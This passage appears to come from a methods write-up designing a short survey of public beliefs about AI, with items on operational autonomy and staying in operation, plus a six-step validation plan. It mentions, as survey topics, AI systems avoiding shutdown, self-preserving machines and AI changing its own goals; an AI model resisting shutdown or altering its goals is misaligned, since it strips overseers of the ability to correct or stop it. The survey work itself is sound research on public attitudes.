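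| **Operational autonomy** | How many of today's AI systems work for a whole day without a person directing or approving each step? | In ten years, how many AI systems will work for a whole day without a person directing or approving each step? | If an AI system worked for a whole day without a person directing or approving each step, how much harm would this cause? | Should companies be allowed to build AI systems that work for a whole day without a person directing or approving each step? |

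None of the questions would ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. The questions about present and future AI would use the same scale, from "none" to "all", so researchers could compare the answers directly. The question about danger would begin with "if", so that people could judge how bad something would be separately from how likely it is. The answers about permission would include "only for some uses", for people who would accept a self-preserving space probe but not a self-preserving household robot. Every question would include "I can't decide" and "I haven't thought about it" as answers.

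The items about staying in operation cover less than self-continuation as a whole, because they leave out machines that merely recharge themselves. They also need a follow-up question about motive, in which people could choose whether an AI would avoid shutdown because it wants to go on existing, because it cannot finish its task when it is off, or because someone programmed it to. Existing surveys give only indirect evidence of a difference between public belief and theory, and this question would test it. Self-government would need its own row, with items about an AI changing its goals.

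Twelve questions at about eight seconds each would take a little over a minute and a half. With four items in every cell, the survey would take more than six minutes and would annoy people with repetition. Before using the short version, researchers would need to test it:

1. Interview about 30 people and ask them to explain each question in their own words. Rewrite any question that several of them misunderstand, such as one where "avoid being shut down" makes them think of a company resisting a lawsuit.
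2. Run a pilot with a few hundred people and ask which AI system they had in mind. If half were thinking of a chatbot and half of a robot, the questions should name one or ask about each.
3. Add a second item to some of the cells for the pilot, to estimate how reliable the single items are. Then check whether a model with one general attitude explains the answers as well as a model with separate beliefs.
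4. Show people randomly assigned descriptions of an invented AI that differ in only one property, and adapt the questions to that AI. Describing it as avoiding shutdown should change the answers about staying in operation much more than the answers about copying.
5. Ask the same people again two weeks later, when few will have changed their minds, and then once a year. Large changes within two weeks would suggest that many answers were guesses.
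6. Compare the answers with a choice that costs something. For example, people who say that nobody should build AI that avoids shutdown should be more willing to give up a slightly better assistant for one that always stops when told to.

The experiment with descriptions is the most important of these tests because it can separate beliefs that people usually hold together. If describing one property changes all the answers about equally, researchers could reasonably average the answers. If it changes only the answers about that property, they should report the properties separately, even if the answers correlate at 0.78.
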